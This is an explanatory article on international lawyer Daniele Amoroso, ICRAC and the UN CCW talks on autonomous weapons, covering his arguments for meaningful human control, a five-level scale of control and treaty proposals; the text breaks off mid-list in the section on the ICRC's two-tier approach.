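# Daniele Amoroso, ICRAC and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

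## The UN talks, ICRAC and Amoroso's first arguments, 2013 to 2018

Daniele Amoroso is a professor of international law at the University of Cagliari who has argued since 2017 for a treaty against autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and uses force against them without human intervention. Those two steps are the weapon's critical functions. Amoroso has written much of his work on the subject with Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology at the University of Naples Federico II. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a non-governmental group of experts, and in 2019 they wrote its working paper on what makes human control over weapon systems "meaningful".

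States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The main text of this 1980 convention holds general provisions, and separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A treaty on AWS could be added as another protocol. After three years of informal meetings, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in December 2016 to explore options for what the UN talks call "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). Its first session, due in August 2017, was cancelled for lack of money, so the group began work that November.

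### Who can block and who can only persuade

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explains that all parties to the convention belong to the GGE and that other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may take part. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) reproduces the group's mandate, which requires it to work and to adopt its report by consensus. Any state party can therefore veto anything from a mandate to negotiate a treaty to a single adjective in a text.

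Civil-society groups have no such power. Their ideas get into an agreed text only when a state takes them up and no other state strikes them out. They can speak during sessions, submit papers, brief delegates informally and hold side events. In April 2018, for example, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs, ran a side event where Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security spoke on human judgement in war, according to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018). The UN report for that year lists the main ways outside expertise reached the group: experts in national delegations, panels that the chair convened, side events, and open calls for contributions on the CCW website.

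### From autonomy to human control

States at the early meetings could not agree on how to define AWS. The British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction". No existing weapon could do that, and British diplomats told the 2016 meeting that AWS "do not, and may never, exist". The US Department of Defense had adopted a much less demanding definition in 2012, close to the one given above.

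Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, chose the American test as a precaution, since the British one would delay regulation indefinitely. They accept that, under the American test, some AWS are already in service. Israel's Iron Dome fires interceptors at incoming rockets and gives its operators only a split second to object, so in practice it operates on its own. The British Brimstone missile meets the definition when it searches for armoured vehicles inside a preset area, but not when a person marks the target with a laser. The South Korean sentry gun Super aEgis II can be switched between two modes, and meets the definition only in the one where it fires without waiting for a human "go".

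The British NGO Article 36, named after the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons, had by then proposed that every weapon should be under "meaningful human control" (MHC), in an April 2013 paper on British policy. MHC requires people to keep enough real control over a weapon's use of force to satisfy law and ethics. The proposal avoided the dispute over definitions by moving the discussion from what the machine is to what its users have to do. Human Rights Watch soon defined AWS by the lack of meaningful human intervention, and in 2015 a large group of AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. By 2017 a little over two dozen states had endorsed MHC. Its vagueness probably helped, because a government could support it without saying how much control it meant.

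Some lawyers wondered whether MHC was becoming customary international law, which grows out of the consistent practice of states. Amoroso and Tamburrini thought it was not, because too few states had endorsed it, most of those states had no prospect of building such weapons, and they disagreed about what it entailed. Amoroso and Tamburrini instead tried to show that existing law already implies the requirement, and that the reasons behind it also indicate how much control a given weapon needs.

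### ICRAC, and who spoke for it

ICRAC dates from 2009 and was ICRAC (2018) told the GGE, "a founding member" of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

 

ICRAC's members work in robotics, AI, ethics, law and arms control. In the mission statement on its website, ICRAC asks states to discuss a ban on armed autonomous systems and the danger that such machines make armed conflict more likely. Its membership page lists Amoroso and Tamburrini under "Members", separately from the chair, vice-chairs and other officers.

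Amoroso at least registered for the 2019 talks. The participant list of the United Nations (2019), which covers the March and August sessions together, includes him among ten ICRAC delegates, with the misprint "Ms." before his name. There is no sign that he spoke, and the contribution that can be traced to him is a written one. ICRAC's *Archive* holds ten statements to CCW meetings between April 2016 and March 2019. Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who then chaired the group, delivered five, and five colleagues delivered one each. Peter Asaro, who gave the March 2019 statement, also spoke for the group that August, according to ICRAC (2019). Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) has an unnamed man speaking for ICRAC on 4 August 2021, but nothing connects him with Amoroso.

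### Three arguments about killing people

In their 2017 article in *Global Jurist*, Amoroso and Tamburrini divide the arguments against AWS into deontological ones, which concern duties and rights that hold whatever the results, and consequentialist ones, which concern the results. There are three deontological arguments. Amoroso and Tamburrini took most of the material from earlier writers, but they tested the scope of each argument and fitted the arguments together themselves.

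The first argument starts from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and precaution requires all feasible steps to spare them. Amoroso and Tamburrini ask that an AWS respect these rules at least as well as a competent and conscientious soldier. It would have to recognise surrender, injury and deception in the confusion of battle, and tell when a civilian has joined the fighting. It would also have to weigh very different considerations against each other. They imagine a commander who judges an attack proportionate despite the expected civilian deaths, but still holds back, knowing from months of living with the troops what killing civilians would do to their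 morale. They argue that no foreseeable machine could make that judgement, so a commander who delegates it fails in a duty that comes with the position.

The obvious reply is that machines improve. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and several lawyers have argued that robots could eventually aim better than soldiers and fire more cautiously, since they have no life to protect and feel neither fear nor anger. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this is possible, so they hold that the IHL argument supports a moratorium, or special rules, in settings where civilians are at risk, but not a permanent ban. The concession was wise, because evidence about the limits of machine perception goes out of date quickly. They quote, for example, a 2011 remark that drones could not tell a sleeping dog from a bush. Their point about proportionality has lasted better, because assessing proportionality depends more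 on judgement than on perception.

The second argument concerns blame, and runs as follows:

1. However accurate they become, AWS will sometimes err, in ways alien to human beings, and some of those errors will have the outward form of war crimes.
2. A machine is not a moral agent, so responsibility has to fall on a person.
3. Many people have a hand in designing, buying and deploying the weapon, and the share of each may fall short of a crime.
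4. A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. Where even the designers cannot explain why the system acted as it did, a prosecutor may be unable to prove one.
5. Some crimes would therefore have no criminal, contrary to the principle of individual criminal responsibility that the Nuremberg Tribunal affirmed.

Amoroso and Tamburrini illustrate the third step with an autonomous aircraft that mistakes certain civilian buildings for military ones in 5 per cent of cases. The programmer releases the software anyway. The manufacturer falsely reports the rate as 0.5 per cent, the defence secretary passes on only a vague warning, and a commander interprets that warning generously. The aircraft bombs a hospital. All four have behaved badly, but Amoroso and Tamburrini think it would be unfair to charge any of them with a war crime.

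Military law already holds commanders liable for crimes by subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish, under the doctrine of command responsibility. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this doctrine presupposes effective control over the subordinate, and that a commander has little control over a weapon that acts without supervision and faster than a person can react. They also think that making the state pay would not be enough, because only criminal law deters and punishes individuals.

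The argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on its fourth step, the opacity of the machine's choices. Without that step, the hospital story would be much the same with an ordinary guided missile and a forged test report. The authors also later accept that Iron Dome may operate autonomously, and say that if it hits people, the officer who deployed it, the programmers and the manufacturers can answer for their culpable acts or omissions. If blame can be assigned there, an opponent may ask why stricter duties on designers and commanders could not close the gap elsewhere.

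The third ground, human dignity, applies however well the machine performs. Asaro argued in 2012 that a killing is arbitrary unless it rests on a considered and informed decision, and that only a human being can appreciate the value of the life at stake, so killing by AWS is always arbitrary. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued from the victim's right to be treated as a complete and unique human being, above all when their life is in question. An AWS applies rules fixed in advance or learned from past data, so the person it targets cannot appeal to anyone's humanity.

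But dignity may not depend on who decides to kill. The victim of a cruise missile has nobody to appeal to either, and a soldier who fires in panic hardly considers the value of life. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, a critic of the dignity argument, but don't answer him at length. Their main support is the legal argument that the basic tenets of humanitarian and human rights law are *jus cogens*, norms that allow no exceptions for the sake of a greater good. A sceptic can accept that and still deny that those tenets require a human decision behind each killing. In a footnote, Amoroso and Tamburrini add a different reason, which is that compassion sometimes leads soldiers to spare people whom the law would let them kill, while a machine that always killed when the law allowed it would not. This is easier to defend, but it is now an argument about saving lives,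 so the lives lost to soldiers' anger and fear count against it.

### Stability and the pace of war

All three arguments concern people in the weapon's path, so they hardly apply to an AWS that attacks a satellite, an empty installation or another machine. For such targets, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue from consequences. Defenders of AWS also argue from consequences when they predict that more accurate fire will cause fewer casualties. Amoroso and Tamburrini call that view narrow because it assumes that nothing important changes outside the battlefield.

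They draw on a 2015 ICRAC memorandum for the wider effects of AWS: an arms race, the weapons' spread to terrorists and repressive governments, unpredictable encounters between opposing systems, and battles too fast for people to follow. Their most serious examples concern nuclear deterrence. Fast swarms might destroy an opponent's arsenal before it could retaliate. Autonomous underwater vehicles might trail the submarines that are meant to survive a first strike, which could make nuclear war more likely even if the vehicles never hurt anyone. These vehicles would need autonomy because radio signals travel badly in salt water.

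Amoroso and Tamburrini also argue that AWS would weaken a domestic restraint on war. Voters and parliaments restrain governments partly because soldiers die, and the two cite 2013, when the United States and Britain drew back from attacking Syria. Leaders who could send robots instead of troops would find it easier to use force, including unlawful force. The lawyer Markus Wagner had objected that the legality of going to war does not depend on the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree with him about any single attack, but they read the UN Charter as also requiring policies that serve peace, which they argue a general permission for AWS would not do.

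They conclude that the dangers outweigh the benefits by judging how severe the dangers are, without assigning probabilities to either. They also admit that controls on transfers might keep AWS out of the wrong hands, and that purely defensive systems need not be destabilising.

The deontological and consequentialist arguments can conflict. An accurate AWS that killed people without upsetting the balance of power might pass the consequentialist test and fail the deontological one. The article gives priority to deontological conclusions wherever they apply and lets consequences decide the remaining cases. Under this approach, the human control required varies among weapons already in service. A sentry gun should need human approval before it fires. Brimstone's operators should assess the area beforehand and be able to call off the strike. Iron Dome may act alone within zones that officers have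 set, since it targets rockets and doesn't threaten anyone's deterrent. A destabilising weapon could be banned even under full human control, though the article acknowledges that this aim might look far-fetched given how much resistance the narrower proposal had met.

### From the journal to governments

Amoroso next addressed national governments. According to his profile on ICRAC's website, he took part in a 2017 workshop on new military technologies at the Heinrich Böll Foundation in Berlin, which is close to the German Greens. In 2018 the foundation published *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study by Amoroso, Tamburrini and three other ICRAC members: Noel Sharkey, the political scientist Frank Sauer and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. Its subtitle presents the military use of AI as a litmus test for Germany's foreign and security policy.

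In Italy, Amoroso and Tamburrini promoted an appeal by researchers in AI, robotics and computing, together with the computer scientist Diego Latella and Francesco Vignarca of the Italian disarmament network. The *Appello dei ricercatori di intelligenza artificiale, robotica e informatica e discipline collegate* is undated, but it refers to the CCW session of 25 to 29 March 2019 as upcoming, and states had scheduled that session only in November 2018. It condenses the 2017 article into a page, arguing that autonomous weapons threaten humanitarian law, break the chain of command, let a machine decide on life or death, leave the victim with no one to appeal to, and accelerate conflicts beyond human understanding. The signatories asked the Italian government and parliament to take a firm stand against autonomous weapons and to join the states in favour of a binding treaty to ban them.

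Meanwhile, the GGE affirmed ten possible guiding principles in its 2018 report, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Under the second, people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Amoroso and Tamburrini could welcome that premise, but the principle does not specify how much control responsibility requires, and a state can accept responsibility for a weapon it does not control in any detail.

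At the August session, Austria, Brazil and Chile went further, proposing a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of LAWS. Human Rights Watch (2018) backed the idea and asked for negotiations to begin in 2019. The UN report lists the proposal alongside a political declaration, further work on existing law, and the view that no new legal measures were needed. The report's summary omits the word "meaningful" and describes the proposal in terms of "human control" alone.

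The prospects for negotiating new law were poor from the start. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported that France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had all rejected such negotiations in April, and any one of them could block a mandate. UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* recounts that delegates approved the August session's report at 1.15 in the morning, after the five official days had run out. The report's only recommendation was to continue under the existing mandate. In November 2018 the parties agreed to do so and scheduled two GGE sessions for the following year.

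## The 2019 working paper: what meaningful human control would require

Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote ICRAC's fourth working paper, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, for delegates at the GGE session of 20 and 21 August 2019. Most governments already accepted that people should keep some control over weapons, but they had not settled what the control had to consist of. Amoroso and Tamburrini tried to define it in enough detail for a treaty. In *Filling the Empty Box*, a shorter version that the European Society of International Law published that September, they called meaningful human control as it then stood "little more than an empty box".

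### What the human is there to do

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive one task for the human from each of their earlier arguments about humanitarian law, blame and dignity. Because a weapon may break humanitarian law, someone has to act as a fail-safe and stop a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or causing them excessive harm. Because a machine cannot stand trial, someone has to be involved closely enough for a court to hold them responsible if the weapon does something unlawful. Dignity requires that a moral agent take the decisions that affect the life, body or property of people in the war, including enemy soldiers. Amoroso and Tamburrini mostly set aside the 2017 arguments about stability, noting only that human decisions would limit the pace of attacks to the speed of human reactions, except in some defensive systems.

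Human control does not work if operators simply follow the system's advice. People tend to trust automated advice too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Training should therefore teach soldiers where a system fails or is likely to fail. One example is when it encounters an enemy's autonomous weapons or hostile software, because designers can hardly model such encounters in advance.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also want the weapon's design to support human control. They ask for interpretability, which means that operators get information about the machine's data processing in a form they can understand, and explainability, which means that the machine can provide reasons for what it suggests or is about to do. In a footnote they recommend sensors that extend a person's own senses, alongside those that report only what an algorithm has inferred. An operator with a view of the street,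 for example, may notice children who would not appear on a display that shows only a symbol marked "vehicle".

These conditions were hard to meet in 2019. Deep neural networks, which had brought large gains in image recognition, mostly failed both, and researchers on explainable AI had not yet solved the problem. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that a weapon that fails the conditions cannot be under meaningful human control, however closely someone watches it.

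### Too loose or too strict

Training and design prepare the operator, but they do not settle which decisions a person must take. Amoroso and Tamburrini thought most existing answers were flawed because each offered one formula for every weapon and every use.

The Dutch formula was the most permissive. It came from two government advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV). Their *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) distinguished a "narrow loop", in which a weapon selects and engages a particular target, from a "wider loop" that also includes setting objectives, choosing the weapon and planning the attack. The advisers held that nobody need be in the narrow loop if a person has decided to launch a weapon against one type of target, in a limited area and for a limited time. Their definition of an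 autonomous weapon assumed that no one could stop the attack after launch.

The advisers were partly answering ICRAC, which in 2014 had asked that commanders have full awareness of the target area and a quick way to abort. They replied that people had fought without perfect awareness "since the invention of the catapult". That is true, but a catapult, unlike an autonomous weapon, does not search for its target. *The Netherlands* (Zwanenburg and van Amstel, 2017) reports that the government adopted the advisers' definition in March 2016. The government also agreed that autonomous weapons under meaningful human control leave no accountability gap, and rejected fully autonomous weapons without such control. The Netherlands (2019) told the GGE that the targeting process lets people make the necessary legal assessments and that "the existing legal framework suffices".

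Amoroso and Tamburrini grant that the wider loop may suit deliberate targeting, where planners attack a known objective that they can map. They find it unhelpful for dynamic targeting, where the weapon pursues whatever targets turn up. A state owes civilians care throughout an attack, and it can meet that duty only through people who can still influence events. A loitering munition, which circles over an area for a long time in search of something to hit, may strike in circumstances very different from those at launch. This criticism makes the Dutch view sound looser than it was. The advisers wanted commanders to know how likely the sensors were to err and to hold back a weapon unsuited to its surroundings, though nobody could revise the decision after launch.

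Other proposals demand the same strict control in all cases. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey 2018), ICRAC's previous working paper, fits this description, though Amoroso and Tamburrini do not name it. It graded five kinds of control and accepted only those in which a person deliberates about the target or, given enough time, chooses it from a list. Applied to all weapons, that standard would outlaw systems whose lawfulness hardly anyone disputes, such as Iron Dome, the American Phalanx gun and the German MANTIS, all of which shoot down incoming projectiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini hoped that allowing these systems would reduce some governments' resistance to MHC.

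The United States had also objected to a single formula. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), which Amoroso and Tamburrini cite, it wrote that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. American officials, too, used Phalanx as an example, along with the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems, and expected autonomous functions to become the better choice in more situations as engineers improved them.

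But the United States opposed new international standards, arguing that technology would soon make them obsolete, and wanted each state to rely on its own weapons reviews. Amoroso and Tamburrini would apply strict control by default, with exceptions only where states have jointly agreed on them. A weapon that nobody foresaw would therefore start out under strict control, while under the American approach its use would initially be limited only by its owner's review.

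At its August 2019 session, the GGE agreed on a further guiding principle that the quality and extent of human-machine interaction should reflect the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. Amoroso and Tamburrini thought their perspective seemed to underlie it. But the principle sets no default, and American diplomats could just as easily have seen the US perspective in it.

### Five levels and the rules that choose among them

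Amoroso and Tamburrini took their scale of control from Sharkey and changed it slightly. They also came to different verdicts.

| Level | Who does what | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Sharkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Default | Ideal |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Default | Acceptable if the person can deliberate |
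| L3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve before the attack | By agreed exception, for known targets or places without civilians | Unacceptable |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks while a supervisor can override it or abort | By agreed exception, for purely defensive systems | Unacceptable |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks on goals set at planning or activation, with no further human part | Excluded, with one narrow proviso | Unacceptable |

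Amoroso and Tamburrini make small but important changes to Sharkey's levels. In Sharkey's L4, the person has "restricted time to veto", and the shortage of time is a large part of the case against it. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a supervisor with the power to abort, but don't mention the time limit. Their L5 mentions goals set in advance, so it covers the Dutch idea of a wider loop.

"If-then" rules assign a level to each use of a weapon. The authors call them bridge rules because they connect general principles with particular systems. The "if" part describes the use by three sets of properties:

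- What the mission is: offensive or defensive, against known targets or targets of opportunity, and against people and the vehicles or buildings they occupy or against empty ones.
- Where it takes place: how changeable the surroundings are, whether civilians or friendly forces are present, and whether the enemy has autonomous systems there.
- How the weapon works: above all, whether it loiters, relies on learned decision-making or operates in a swarm, since these abilities make it harder to predict.

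The CCW already contains a rule of this sort. Its protocol on incendiary weapons forbids using air-delivered ones against any military objective inside a concentration of civilians.

The "then" part sets the level of human control, which is L1 or L2 by default. States may agree to L3 for deliberate targeting, since people chose the target at the planning stage. They may also agree to it for attacks on people or occupied targets in settings such as the high seas or a desert, if no civilians are present. A person must still approve each attack there, because some of the enemy may have surrendered or be too badly wounded to fight. Amoroso and Tamburrini apply this to the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot in the demilitarised zone. Their reason for requiring approval comes from humanitarian law, so someone unconvinced by the dignity argument could still accept most of the scheme.

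Only systems with exclusively defensive functions may use L4. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming always count in favour of L1 or L2. L5 is incompatible with meaningful human control unless the limits on space and time are so strict that every targeting decision is "entirely and reliably traceable" to a person.

### The rules applied

A munition that circles over a town looking for mobile rocket launchers would require L1 or L2, because no exception fits. The mission is offensive, the targets move and have crews, civilians live all around, and the loitering makes the weapon less predictable. The munition may propose launchers to attack, but an operator has to choose one. If jamming cuts the link before the operator chooses, the munition must not attack. Armed forces would then lose the ability to work without communications, which AIV/CAVV count among the main advantages of autonomy.

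An attack on a fuel depot that planners have found on a map can go ahead at L3. Before the strike, an operator confirms that nothing relevant has changed, and withholds approval if, for example, a column of refugees has stopped at the gate. But if the weapon also loiters or uses learned image recognition, those properties are reasons to require L1 or L2 instead. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not say which consideration should take priority, so negotiators would have to decide that for each type of weapon.

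Phalanx and Iron Dome protect people against shells and missiles, which have nobody on board, so L4 is enough, meaning that the system may select targets and fire while a supervisor watches. This is slightly stricter than the position in the 2017 article, under which Iron Dome could act alone. But "defensive" could also describe the American Patriot system. Sharkey recounts that Patriot missiles hit two aircraft from their own side during the Iraq war, one British and one American, and three pilots died. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not list Patriot among their examples for L4, and an agreed exception would have to state whether it covered systems that also fire at aircraft.

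Self-guided missiles are harder to classify. Most "fire-and-forget" missiles lock onto a target that a person has already picked, so they count as L1. Some can fly in a salvo and divide among themselves a group of tanks that a person has identified. Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as L1 too, because the order amounts to "destroy that specific line of enemy tanks", even though each missile seems to select its own target.

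Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the British Brimstone missile as a borderline case when it searches a "kill box", an area that the operator marks out. Brimstone cannot loiter, so the operator has to be convinced that there are valid targets in the box, or the missile will be wasted. But the missile still picks the target, and Amoroso and Tamburrini see a "missing link" between the human decision and the strike. They advise against an exception for this mode, though they had been more lenient in their 2017 article.

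They support this verdict with Brimstone's history. An earlier version could work only in the autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent request for a version that let a person select the target by laser. This is good evidence that a leading user thought the mode wrong for that campaign, but weak evidence against using it to attack a tank column on an empty plain.

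If Brimstone's kill box fails the test, the HARM anti-radar missile and the SMArt 155 artillery shell probably fail too, unless they search an area small enough to fall under the proviso on L5. The United States lists both among common weapons that sense a category of target and steer towards it, and denies that any decision passes to the machine. The flexible scheme might then outlaw some long-accepted weapons, which is the same fault that Amoroso and Tamburrini find in uniform strict control.

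### What the treaty would contain

Amoroso and Tamburrini list six things that a convention or a new CCW protocol should contain as a minimum:

1. A preamble that sets out the ethical and legal concerns, to guide the interpretation of the rest.
2. A general rule that all weapon systems must be under MHC, followed by separate parts on training, design and use.
3. Duties to teach commanders and operators the limits of autonomous targeting and how to resist automation bias. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers already includes a training duty.
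4. Duties to make weapons interpretable and explainable, with technical details in an annex if necessary.
5. Rules on use, with L1 and L2 as the default and bridge rules for the exceptions.
6. Transparency, verification and confidence-building measures. States might have to tell one another which weapons they want to treat as exceptions and on what grounds, and to keep records of each engagement.

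They expected the rules on use to be the hardest to negotiate. Others were drafting treaty language at the time, including Welsh (2019), a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, who wrote two partial versions of a sixth CCW protocol. One version put a human "in the loop" between selection and engagement, and the other was based on the Dutch wider loop. Each sets a single standard of human control, whereas the ICRAC paper would vary the standard with the weapon and its use.

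Amoroso and Tamburrini doubted that the CCW would soon take up the negotiating mandate that Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed, but pointed out that states might negotiate elsewhere, as they had for the convention banning anti-personnel mines.

### Exceptions, approvals and inspections

Governments will want exceptions for the weapons they favour. As a safeguard, Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow lower levels of human control only by international agreement, for particular types and models of weapon and particular uses. This could work well once a treaty exists. Before then, states would be negotiating the treaty and its exceptions together, and those with the largest arsenals could refuse to join unless the exceptions were generous. A state would also have to report why it thought an exception applied to its weapon, but Amoroso and Tamburrini do not say who would decide if other states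 disagreed.

Approval at L3 could easily become a formality. Sharkey cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings with a display for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate. According to Digital Watch, Sharkey warned at a side event in April 2018 that bias affects L2 too, because people assume that one of the listed options must be right. The United States also observed that an operator who presses a button by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment".

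Amoroso and Tamburrini rely on training and design to prevent this, and allow L3 only where people have already chosen the target or civilians are absent. These limits would reduce the damage from careless approvals. But they cite no experiment showing that training or better displays remove the bias, and an operator who has seen a hundred correct recommendations has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. Careful definitions can help a little. The Netherlands' 2024 *Submission in accordance with resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons systems* treats a weapon that needs human input after activation as autonomous if that input is "merely nominal", though someone would still have to find out whether it was.

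Verification would be difficult, because a sentry gun that needs human approval to fire can look exactly like one that does not. The SGR-A1 reportedly had a fully autonomous mode. As far as Amoroso and Tamburrini could tell in 2019, nobody had activated it, but an inspector could not confirm this by looking at the gun. They propose checking the engagement records instead, an idea they take from a 2013 paper by their ICRAC colleagues Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann. A treaty organisation could request the records when it had enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous operation. But such evidence may be hard to get without the records, which the suspected state itself would hold. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that they do not discuss verification in detail.

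Missile defence is hard to reconcile with the explainability requirement. The 2019 working paper acknowledges in a footnote that a sudden or massed attack may require a response faster than humans can react, and that a person may be unable to follow some defensive functions. It suggests a special regime for these systems, with displays that colour each incoming object by how closely it resembles a known projectile. An operator might notice something odd that way, but would hardly have time to act on it.

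The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation unconnected with ICRAC, submitted *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) to the same GGE session. According to the paper, a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so. By that standard, an Iron Dome officer with a split second to object is closer to L5 than to L4.

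If so, Iron Dome is acceptable mainly because it fires only at projectiles, within a zone that people set beforehand. The Dutch advisers reasoned in much the same way, and Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, extends this reasoning to weapons that nobody can call back. In Wood's view, users control a weapon by limiting where, when and against what it operates. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Its commander could keep it away from farmland, or send it there only at night, when enemy tanks are still out but farmers are very unlikely to be.

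Wood calls the demand for human control over each individual attack a "ban in disguise" and objects that it would also ban anti-missile systems. Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid that objection by making an exception for L4, and in their proviso on L5 they concede that limits set in advance are sometimes enough. They disagree with Wood about how tight the limits must be. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception even for a missile that cannot loiter and searches a single marked box, while Wood would let a weapon search for targets across farmland at night if its commander had good reason to think the farmers were at home.

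## Later work and the two-tier approach, 2019 to 2025

The GGE finished its August 2019 session with eleven guiding principles, the ten from 2018 and a new one on human-machine interaction. The CCW's parties endorsed them that November. Under the principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, people keep responsibility for decisions to use them, and the weapons operate within a chain of human command. States should review new weapons for legality, guard them against hackers and terrorists, and avoid describing them as if they were people. Policy should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology, and the CCW is an appropriate place to discuss these weapons.

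The principles prohibit no weapon and do not define AWS. They do not mention "meaningful human control" or specify whether a commander must approve each attack or only plan the mission. They also allow human involvement at various stages of a weapon's life, so a government can limit it to design and planning and still claim to follow them. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), welcomed the principle on human responsibility but wrote that it was "exactly where the international consensus stops".

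### New arguments for the 2019 model

That article appeared in *Ethics & International Affairs*. In another article of the same period, *In Search of the ‘Human Element’*, Amoroso and Tamburrini also recommend varying human control from case to case. The five levels and the bridge rules come from the 2019 working paper with few changes. Most of the new work is in the supporting arguments, where they now answer several philosophers by name.

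Amoroso and Tamburrini's argument from humanitarian law no longer depends on machines being worse than soldiers overall. When researchers tested image-recognition systems with inputs meant to fool them, the systems mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors no soldier would make. They infer that an AWS could outperform soldiers on average and still cause a disaster that a person would have prevented. Since people and machines fail in different situations, the duty to take all feasible precautions favours using both. Better technology would undermine this argument less easily than the 2017 one. However, the argument assumes that human supervisors prevent more errors than they cause, and the evidence on automation bias gives some reason to doubt that.

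On blame, Amoroso and Tamburrini reply to Susanne Burri, who thinks the problem goes away if a conscientious commander deploys an AWS only where it can recognise conditions that make killing permissible. They also respond to Johannes Himmelreich, who says a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without the order. They object that commanders cannot count on having this control unless they know that the real battlefield resembles the one they have in mind. The Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition, can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. In that time the enemy may move a radar next to a school or a hospital, and the commander could plausibly plead ignorance.

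The example is better than the 2017 story of the bombed hospital, which required a series of people to be careless. But a commander who launches a weapon that can operate for nine hours, knowing that radars move, seems reckless. If recklessness is enough for a war crime, much of the accountability gap closes. Amoroso and Tamburrini included recklessness among the guilty states of mind in 2019, but the 2021 article mentions only intent and knowledge.

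Burri also argues that a machine no more disrespects its victim than a lion disrespects its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this reduces the decision to kill to a check that the target is lawful. They follow Robert Sparrow, who holds that even enemies must acknowledge each other as persons, and that this is impossible when nobody decides whether the target lives. They therefore argue that human control should make every life-or-death decision traceable to someone's intention. Because they still reject Brimstone's kill box, that intention has to be more specific than "any tank in this area", but they do not say by how much.

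They call the model principled, differentiated and prudential. It is principled because people must always be able to stop a malfunction, answer for a crime and make the moral decisions. It is differentiated because how people do this varies with the weapon and its use. It is prudential because its default is strict, which they justify by the uncertain behaviour of AWS.

The rules changed in two places. In 2019, L4 was open to systems with exclusively defensive functions, but in 2021 it was open only to those with "exclusively anti-materiel defensive functions". This excludes a sentry gun that defends a base by shooting at people. It probably also excludes a Patriot battery that fires at crewed aircraft, though a government could argue that an aircraft is materiel. The rule on loitering, learned decision-making and swarming became slightly looser. In the working paper these abilities "always"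 counted towards L1 or L2, while in 2021 they did so "in principle", which gives negotiators more room when a loitering weapon attacks a target that people have already mapped.

### Could the model lead to a treaty?

Amoroso and Tamburrini still hoped that negotiable exceptions for systems like Iron Dome would reduce the military powers' resistance to a binding instrument. They thought the ICRC's recent call for new binding rules might prove "a game changer".

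The exceptions address only part of the resistance. In 2018 the United States had objected not only to a single standard for every weapon but also, in principle, to new international standards. The strict default might even put some governments off, because they would need other states' agreement before using a new weapon at L3 or L4.

Switzerland had proposed a less ambitious "compliance-based approach", under which each state would strictly review its own weapons. It won wide support among military powers. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that national reviews could apply their model, and that the US directive of 2012 came close to it. The directive let weapons choose targets alone only when they used non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel. Supervised systems could defend staffed bases and crewed vehicles as long as they did not select humans as targets. But senior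 officials could override the policy, so a weapon that failed an American review might later pass. Another state's reviewers might also use quite different criteria.

### The ICRC's two tiers

In May 2021, in its *Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the ICRC called for prohibitions on some AWS and limits on the rest, a combination known as the two-tier approach. It would prohibit unpredictable AWS, meaning those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also prohibit using AWS to target people, both on ethical grounds and to protect civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers.

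All other AWS would be subject to limits:

- on the types of target, which Amoroso (2025), in *The Legality of Autonomous Weapons Systems under International Humanitarian Law*, describes as only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks;
- on how long, over how large an area and on what scale the weapon operates;
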